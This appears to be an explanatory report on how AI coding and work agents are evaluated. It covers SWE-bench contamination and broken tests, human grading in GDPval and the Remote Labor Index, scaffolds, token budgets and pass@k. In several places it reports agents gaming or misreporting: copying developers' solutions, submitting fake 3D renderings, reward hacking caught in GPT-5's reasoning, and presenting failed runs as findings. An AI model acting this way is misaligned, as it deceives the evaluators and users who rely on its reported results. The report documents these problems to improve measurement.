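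All three models had memorized at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem's description and the exact fix when given only the problem's identifying number. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for another problem from a fragment of its description.

This is strong evidence that the answers had leaked into training data, but it doesn't show how much the leak raised scores. OpenAI published examples but no count of the problems each model had memorized. A model may also have memorized a repair that it could have worked out anyway. The 31 nearly impossible problems are better evidence that the leak raised scores, because ability alone does not easily explain how models passed them.

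In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It argued that improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. This argument is convincing for the last few points, where the remaining problems were often unfair and the answers had been public for years. The audit gives much less reason to think that memorization explains the earlier rise from 33% to 75%. OpenAI had already warned, when it released Verified in 2024, that models trained on internet text had probably seen the problems.

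### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems that Scale AI collected from 41 software projects. Scale AI published 731 of them and kept 858 similar ones private so that it could later check whether models had been tuned to the public set. The other 276 come from startups' private code.

The public set of SWE-bench Pro includes only projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. The licences don't make training impossible, but they may have helped. When OpenAI ran its contamination test on Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

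Pro is also harder. Its repairs each change at least ten lines and average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 problems need only one or two lines. To keep the tests fair, people rewrote the descriptions, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests expect. Naming the functions would have prevented the failure in Pylint.

Scale Labs, the research site of Scale AI, reported that most top models scored over 70% on Verified when Pro launched in September 2025. GPT-5, the best model on Pro, solved only 23.3% of its public problems. Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of the public problems and 17.8% of the private ones, which came from the startups' code. The gap might reflect leaked answers, harder code or chance, since the private set is small.

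Eight months later the best public score was 80.3%. Better models can't account for all of the increase, because the launch score was low for reasons unrelated to the model. The paper by Deng and colleagues lists a score of 41.8% for GPT-5 at a high effort setting on the same 731 problems, 18 points above the launch score.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, raised early doubts about the tests. It independently reviewed the whole public set and judged 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable. Some required exact names that an agent could only guess or remember. Pro's maintainers did not reply to a report of these findings.

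In May 2026 the startup Datacurve drew 30 Pro problems at random and had ten model set-ups attempt each one three times. A language model then judged the attempts independently of Pro's tests. By its judgement, the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat, in *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, reported a combined error rate of about a third. Adding the two figures is valid only if both are shares of all attempts. If 24% is a share of the correct solutions and 8.5% a share of the wrong ones, the overall error rate is between 8.5% and 24%.

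Datacurve also found that two Claude models obtained the developers' own solution in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. This difference can distort a ranking even if every test is fair. But the audit covered few problems and relied on an AI judge, and Datacurve used it to promote a rival benchmark it was launching.

OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July. A program screened all 731 public problems and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and studying the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers separately examined each flagged problem and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

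This figure is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for Verified. The comparable figure for Verified is 16%, so the replacement appears to have a larger share of broken problems. But the later audit was more thorough. It screened the whole public set and also checked for tests that were too lenient, while the earlier one covered only problems that a model often failed.

Most of the faults again caused correct solutions to fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a problem from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions ask for one space but the hidden test expects two. Tests that let incomplete work pass were the main fault in 9.4% of the set according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review.

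Excluding those lenient cases, about a quarter of Pro's public problems are liable to fail a correct solution. An agent that followed the instructions and never guessed a hidden requirement would then score around 75%. This is only a rough limit, because a broken test does not reject every correct solution. The best score was already 80.3%, so if the audit is right, leading agents must have passed some of the faulty problems by luck, by knowing the project's conventions, or by remembering or finding the answer.

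By late 2026 Pro was no longer the standard programming benchmark, though it had not disappeared. In mid-June, before OpenAI's audit, Artificial Analysis had replaced it with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied solutions. The switch changed the order of the leading agents. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. With DeepSWE, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73.

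Others kept using Pro with precautions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs it for its public AI Dashboard, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says staff first reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 to validate their set-up. This shows that the score is repeatable, but faulty tests would produce the same grading errors in both sets of runs. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a new scientific model, still includes a Pro score, but from a test environment altered so that agents could not find the answers. Such changes make sense, but they make scores from different sources harder to compare.

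OpenAI has not named another replacement, but has asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. DeepSWE fits that description. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 original tasks whose solutions never went into the projects' public code, and its hand-written graders check what a program does rather than how it is written. In May, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, even though their sample solutions add over five times as much code as Pro's. Models could not have memorised these solutions, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the progress on the older benchmarks. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE.

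Datacurve reports that DeepSWE's graders wrongly pass 0.3% of attempts and wrongly fail 1.1%, but these figures come from its own audit, which used the same AI judge. With 113 tasks, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Combining several tests is one way to depend less on any single grader. Lee used an index of several programming benchmarks to compare the latest models for Epoch AI in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 164 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

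### Would the developers accept the code?

A fair test can still miss much of what makes code useful. METR has run two studies in which people reviewed agents' code as they would a colleague's. The first, *Research Update* (2025), used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. These tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 points).

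METR's staff then examined 15 of the agent's submissions, including four that had passed the tests. The projects could not have used any of them without changes. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. This is a rough guess by people who did not maintain the projects. Both projects have unusually high standards, and METR had spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions.

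For a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 changes written by five AI models. A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change, and asked them to overlook missing tests, which the agents had not been asked to write.

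Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score and scaled the models' results accordingly, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' verdicts were on average 24 points lower than the automatic scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

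The reasons for rejection varied in seriousness. Often the code worked but was wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. In other cases it broke something elsewhere or didn't solve the reported problem, which means that faulty code had passed the tests. The newer Anthropic models did better with the maintainers, mainly because their code was cleaner. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than theirs.

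The comparison puts agents at a disadvantage in one respect, because each had a single attempt and could not respond to a review as human developers normally do. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the complaints. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they usually rely on, and might have recognised some of the human repairs. The study does not show how much of the models' success came from memory, because a maintainer would probably also accept a human repair that a model had remembered.

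METR assumed that any change the tests rejected was bad. In a side check of 31 rejected changes, covering 27 problems, it found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid repair. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, whereas many changes fail simply because they are wrong, especially when a weaker model wrote them. METR's sample was also small and not random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five.

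The choice of grader matters even more when researchers convert the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on these problems was about 50 minutes when graded by the automatic tests and about eight minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both numbers are imprecise because most of Verified's problems are short and the curve has to extend beyond them, but METR considers the large gap between the two numbers its most robust result from this analysis. METR could not tell whether the horizon also grows more slowly under human review.

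## Grading paid work and open-ended tasks by hand

METR's maintainers reviewed code that a program could also test. No such program exists for a floor plan, a slide deck or a research proposal, so people have to do all the grading. They mostly use one of three methods. In a blind comparison, the grader sees an agent's work beside a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. Under an acceptance standard, the grader decides whether a client who had ordered the work would accept it. With a rubric, the grader checks the work against a list of requirements, and the score is the share it meets.

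### GDPval and the professional's version

OpenAI built GDPval to estimate what AI could do for the economy before the effects show up in employment or growth figures. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it takes the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work is digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

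Professionals from these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote the tasks based on their own past work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the product that the professional delivered. Other experts reviewed each task five times on average. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and the scores come from those 220.

The graders work in the task's occupation. They read the request and the files, then rank the unlabelled products. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The headline score is the share of comparisons where the grader judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

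Claude Opus 4.1 led at the launch in autumn 2025 with 47.6%, ahead of GPT-5 at 39% and the older GPT-4o at 12.5%. A second professional of equal skill would score only about 50%, or a bit more since ties count, which is why Patwardhan and colleagues could describe the best models as approaching the quality of experts. All of these models are now several generations old.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. OpenAI had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work, and about half of their ratings were "acceptable but subpar". In another 23%, the new expert preferred the model's version. The other 29% were bad or worse, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons and 29% of those losses were unusable, at least four-fifths of its work was usable by these experts' standards.

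Someone still has to check the model's work to find the fifth that is unusable. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt. If GPT-5 tries first, the expert can check its work and redo the task from scratch whenever the result is worse than a professional's. The model takes about five minutes, the check takes 109, and redoing 61% of the tasks adds 246 on average. The total is 360 minutes, a saving of 11%, although GPT-5 alone works about 90 times faster than the expert. With GPT-4o, the same procedure takes longer than doing the work unaided. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. It also understates the time saved in one respect, since an expert would often repair a subpar draft instead of discarding it.

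### The Remote Labor Index and the reasonable client

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from finished projects. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and bought their past projects for an average of $41 each. From these 550 projects and some others found elsewhere on the web, they kept 240. The projects include games, product designs, architectural drawings, audio production and data analysis. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the freelancer's own deliverable. All but ten projects remain private.

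Trained evaluators and subject experts compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's. The agent passes if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Three people judge each project independently, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

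When the benchmark launched, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 completed four. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables they analysed, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next.

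Scores had risen considerably by July 2026, when the Center published a new round. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The scaffold now included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects. If it had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

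### Why the same model scored 39% and 1.7%

GPT-5 took part in both launches, so its two scores allow a more direct comparison than the two leaders do.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks behind the scores | 220 | 240 |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| Common products | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio, games |
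| What the grader decides | Is it at least as good as the professional's? | Is it as good as the freelancer's, and would a client accept it? |
| Average time per judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5 at launch | 39% | 1.7% |

Project length probably explains part of the gap, since models did best on GDPval tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the index's projects are only about twice as long at the median, which seems too little to explain a drop from 39% to 1.7%. According to 新智元, the Center also found in July that the usual link between human time and difficulty for AI did not hold across the index's varied fields. The number of parts in a project may matter more than its length, because a commission with a model, several renderings and a video fails if any one of them is missing or doesn't match the rest.

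The amount of context an agent gets also affects how well it does. GDPval's requests specify where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When OpenAI cut these directions, shortening the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out what it needed to know. The index uses briefs supplied by the freelancers, and the researchers went back to them when material was missing. Neither test lets an agent ask the client questions. In this respect, the tests differ only in how much they leave the agent to infer, which can be a lot even when a brief contains everything necessary.

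The kind of product probably explains more. GDPval includes some video, audio and engineering drawings, but text and office documents are much more common. Models were already fairly good at software, research and writing, and Mazeika and colleagues deliberately gave these less room because they make up a small part of freelance work. They also excluded some jobs, including back-end programming, because their web-based evaluation platform couldn't handle them. The agents' few successes at launch fit this explanation. They included report writing, code for interactive charts, simple audio editing and the design of logos and advertisements. Agents often failed when finding faults in their work required looking at it, listening to it or playing it, as in architecture and game development.

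The remaining factor is the pass rule, which in practice requires the index's agents to produce work that is both acceptable to a client and as good as a professional's. Matching a professional was the stricter standard on GDPval, where experts considered most of GPT-5's losing work usable. If the index had required only acceptability, its scores should have been higher than GDPval's, all else being equal. The index also compares agents' work with a deliverable that the researchers had already vetted as a successful completion of the project.

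The human reference point also differs. On GDPval, an equally skilled person would score around 50%. The index counts the freelancer's deliverable as a complete success but doesn't measure how often a second competent freelancer would pass, and that rate could be well below 100%. In METR's study of code review, maintainers accepted only 68% of human repairs that their own projects had previously merged. A score of 16.1% on the index may therefore be more than 16.1% of what a person would score, though still a small share.

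Mazeika and colleagues interpret GDPval as evidence that AI can assist many professions, which is different from doing whole projects alone. This is a fair reading of the launch results. A model that drafts a good memo from complete instructions can save a professional some time and still be unable to deliver an animated product video. Reports that quote only one of the two scores omit either the help AI can give or its difficulty with whole projects.

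### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Epoch AI has tried to make its tests more like real employment by using its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research, and research design. Each model received roughly the context a new hire would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Models had one attempt per task and no human help.

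Epoch graded the results against rubrics based on what it expects of employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, consider a task with that score failed, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. The same results can therefore give an average score of 65% and a completion rate near zero. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that automation is two-thirds complete, since models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

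The missing third can include a wrong conclusion. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rubric might still give credit for a working experiment and a clear report. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a crowded chart, where Epoch's designer made a simple one. However, Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step.

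In November Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI had launched Astra that same month, with the slogan "A new standard for professional work" on its launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

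A combined index can hide a gap like this because strengths in one field offset weaknesses in another. Lee found that the previous Astra led the index because of mathematics, where it set a record of 170, while it trailed Fable 5.1 on software. Little of Epoch's daily work resembles a mathematics problem. Chance could also explain part of the gap. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, a 17-point gap can come from just two tasks that one model does almost perfectly and the other fails completely. The predecessors of these two models had tied in October.

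The result is good evidence that the models leading the benchmarks can't yet replace staff at Epoch. It is weaker evidence about other employers, because Epoch's employees designed the tasks around their own jobs, and a research group with a distinctive house style may be harder to satisfy than most offices, or easier than some.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR has had the same difficulty measuring research ability. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested before could do. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. Later that month, METR (2026) used LMCA (Language Model Conceptual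 Argumentation), a collection of rated conceptual arguments, to assess Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning on questions without a checkable answer.

In their 20 November update, Kinniment and colleagues compared open-ended tasks with checkable ones, on which time horizons were still growing exponentially. In one open-ended task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

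METR still found progress, rating the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The finding that no design was useful may also be right if the bar is lower than usefulness, since a proposal can be competent and still not be worth a researcher's time. But the wording of a grade matters a lot, because "borderline above the bar" would make a much more encouraging headline than "none useful".

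The two tasks also pose different problems for graders. Only a few people can judge whether an evaluation is useful, because that depends on what METR already has and needs. For arguments, researchers can collect human ratings once and then compare any number of models against them. This takes much less human effort, but a model with better judgment than the raters would lose points for disagreeing with them.

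Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. There is no obvious scale for rating research ideas that is equivalent to human time, and graders may shift their standard as they get used to better work.

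### The trouble with human graders

Hand grading is slow and expensive. Each GDPval comparison takes more than an hour, so the 1,980 comparisons take around 2,000 hours of expert time for every model. Grading the Remote Labor Index takes far less time because evaluators spend an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, and at most about 20. Three evaluators can each grade all 240 projects in roughly 140 hours of combined work.

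In eleven minutes, a grader can notice a corrupt file or a child-like drawing, but may miss the less visible faults in better work. In July, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings for a 3D modelling project, which a grader could discover only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. Mazeika and colleagues expected their evaluators to disagree more often as agents improved, and suggested more experienced evaluators and longer reviews. They also rechecked the deliverables that passed at launch. Without such checks, graders who work quickly will tend to become more generous as the agents' work looks better on the surface.

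AI graders are an obvious way to save money, but so far they have worked poorly. OpenAI trained a model to predict the experts' preferences on GDPval. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while they agreed with one another 71% of the time. But a grader can agree with experts fairly often and still be biased in one direction. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automatic grader on older agents and tried it on new ones. The grader ranked the new agents in about the right order, but overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. The grader has to open specialised software and spot visual faults, which agents are bad at when they do the work themselves. In November, Epoch found that models were also biased towards their own output, preferring it to better work by people.

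Agreement rates between human graders are also hard to compare. The index's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time at launch, compared with 71% for GDPval's graders, but nearly every project in the index failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, so the 94.4% doesn't show that the evaluators could recognise the same successes. When evaluators had to choose which of two agents had done better, or call it a draw, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, though they rarely picked opposite winners. GDPval's 71% is lower than the index's 94.4% partly because its graders had the harder task of choosing between products of similar quality.

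Small samples limit both tests. When the index launched, the top five agents each succeeded on between three and six of its 240 projects. Even six successes give a confidence interval of about 1% to 5%, so the launch ranking means very little. The rise since then is too large to be chance, because Fable 5's 16.1% has an interval of roughly 12% to 22%. GDPval uses repeated attempts and several graders to reduce the noise on each task, but it has only 220 tasks, so a score near 50% is uncertain by up to about seven percentage points either way.

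Scores also depend on graders' tastes. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Clients may well care about layout, but part of GPT-5's deficit came from defects like the black squares that appeared in over half of its PDF files. Instructing GPT-5 to check the formatting removed the squares and raised its win rate by five points, without any change to the model.

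The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style. Its own models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who disliked AI writing or favoured a particular model could often have guessed where a file came from and let that affect the grade.

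## The agent's software, its budget and repeated attempts

An agent's score depends on its set-up. GPT-5, for example, gained five points on GDPval when it was instructed to check its formatting. The set-up includes the scaffold, the limits on time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the rule for how many attempts count. Changing any of these can change the score, and sometimes how models rank against each other.

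### How METR sets up and checks its runs

METR's staff can try different scaffolds on a set of practice tasks that don't count towards the score. The scaffolds include ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, and commercial coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A scaffold tuned on the scored tasks would probably do better on them than on new tasks.

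For its first time horizons, METR ran most models about eight times per task in one scaffold of its own, slightly modified for o1, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Choosing a scaffold for each model should give a closer measure of what that model can do, but part of the gap between two models may then come from how well METR's staff set each one up.

Each of the six scored runs per task has a token limit and a time limit. Language models and a keyword search flag possible reward hacking, and staff also look for it by hand before METR finalizes the scores. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, because running out halfway through a task is scored as a failure, the same as not knowing how to do it.

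### Vivaria and Inspect

In January 2026 METR moved from Vivaria, evaluation software it had developed in 2023, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It compared the two systems on the tasks of the original suite, using five models:

| Model | 50% time horizon in Vivaria | 50% time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
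| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

When METR compared the scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR considers this reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap in minutes, but its task scores did not differ significantly. The old suite had few long tasks, so a few extra successes on them can probably change a two-hour horizon a lot.

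Average scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher in Inspect on 31. Only three individual tasks showed a significant difference, which could easily happen by chance in a suite of 170. METR then ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on its new suite in both systems. No model's time horizon differed by more than three minutes between the two, and this time o3 did slightly better in Inspect.

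METR therefore attributes most of the change in its published horizons to the new tasks and random noise, and relatively little to the software. That seems right, but the result applies to two competent set-ups run by the same staff. A bad set-up can lower a model's score much more, as with GPT-4 Turbo, which scored very low on SWE-bench without tools.

### Scaffolds and costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

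*AI Agents That Matter* (2024), a paper by Princeton researchers, criticised agent evaluations for leaving out cost. bdtechtalks summarised the argument in *Why AI agent benchmarks are flawed*. A developer can raise an agent's score by sampling hundreds or thousands of answers and using a test or a majority vote to pick one, so a ranking by accuracy alone can reward spending. The paper also warned that agents could overfit small benchmarks with no hidden tasks, and that other people often couldn't reproduce published results. It called for standardised tests, and for agents designed for low cost as well as accuracy.

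Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) try to put this into practice in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Much of this testing was new, because earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

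The choice of scaffold could favour one company over another. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577 to test and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, yet their scores were only two percentage points apart. The models differed too, so the scaffolds may not explain the whole ninefold gap in cost.

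Specialised scaffolds beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons. A company that wants one agent for many different jobs should probably give more weight to the general-purpose scaffold's scores.

Kapoor and colleagues drew a Pareto frontier for each of nine benchmarks, showing the best accuracy available at each level of spending. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model they ran, was on the frontier for only one of the eight benchmarks it ran on. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost less than a hundredth as much per token, was on it for seven of the nine. A very cheap model can be on the frontier with a low score, so this doesn't make Flash a strong agent. The frontier also shifts with prices,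 and the price of o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. When the researchers counted tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three benchmarks.

The researchers also had a language model read the logs from several benchmarks. The logs showed that a scaffold distributed with τ-bench included some of the benchmark's own tasks among its worked examples. The researchers had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results. On three other benchmarks, agents encountered errors such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The scores alone would not have revealed these errors, though agents might have failed some of the tasks anyway.

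The researchers were surprised that a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If the setting had no effect, this share would still be a little above half, because it includes ties. The result therefore suggests that extra reasoning made little consistent difference, and it is weak evidence that extra reasoning lowered accuracy.

### How much budget is enough?

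These were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem to use large budgets better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that extra budget used to make very little difference to results, because many models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, recent models have made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cybersecurity tasks.

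In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five other benchmarks. They raised the token limits, replaced older parts of a long run with a summary so that the model could continue, and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. The table shows the average gain from going beyond the largest budget that published tests typically use.

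| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. The programming gains are small partly because programming tests can already allow large token budgets. But typical budgets for SWE-Bench Pro start at about 473,000 tokens, and a test with a budget that low could miss much more of what an agent can do. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%.

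A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. Agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

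Since time horizons depend on success at long tasks, a tight token limit can shorten them considerably. For the best models on AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks, the 80% time horizon was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from it. It is therefore risky to compare two horizons without knowing both budgets. METR's horizons can't simply be scaled up by the same factor of seven, however, because its tasks are mostly different and its staff check for runs that were short of tokens.

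An equal token limit doesn't guarantee an equal test either, since models differ in how much they accomplish with each token. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (November 2026), a benchmark in which agents lay out analog circuits, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, scored 0.48 using 34.5 million. A cap based on Astra's usage would have cut off many of GLM-5.3's runs, but a shortage of tokens can hardly explain GLM-5.3's lower score here.

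### One success or six

Repeated submissions accounted for much of what McFadyen and colleagues measured. They counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no way to identify which one. When they counted only the first or last submission instead, scores fell on most benchmarks. Compared with counting only the first, accepting any correct submission raised scores by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points if the model was told after each try whether it was right, and 9.3 if it was not.

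Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the tries are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

Two agents with the same average score can differ widely on these measures. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance on every task. It succeeds six times in a row 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶) and at least once in six tries 98.4% of the time. Another agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on a third and has a 50% chance on the rest. Its average is also 50%, but its pass^6 is about 34%, which is the third it always completes plus 1.6% of the third where it has a 50% chance. Its pass@6 is about 66%, because retrying doesn't help with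 the tasks it always fails.

GPT-5 is closer to the second agent. Its time horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third and had mixed results on the rest. "Always" here means in only six runs, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would still pass all six about half the time.

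Which measure is more useful to a buyer depends on whether someone checks the work. If an agent issues refunds without review, pass^k is closer to what customers will experience. If a programmer can test five proposed repairs and keep one that works, pass@5 is more relevant, although the buyer pays for all five attempts and the checking. Relying on pass@k also requires someone to recognise the good attempt, which is often hard with a research report or a design.

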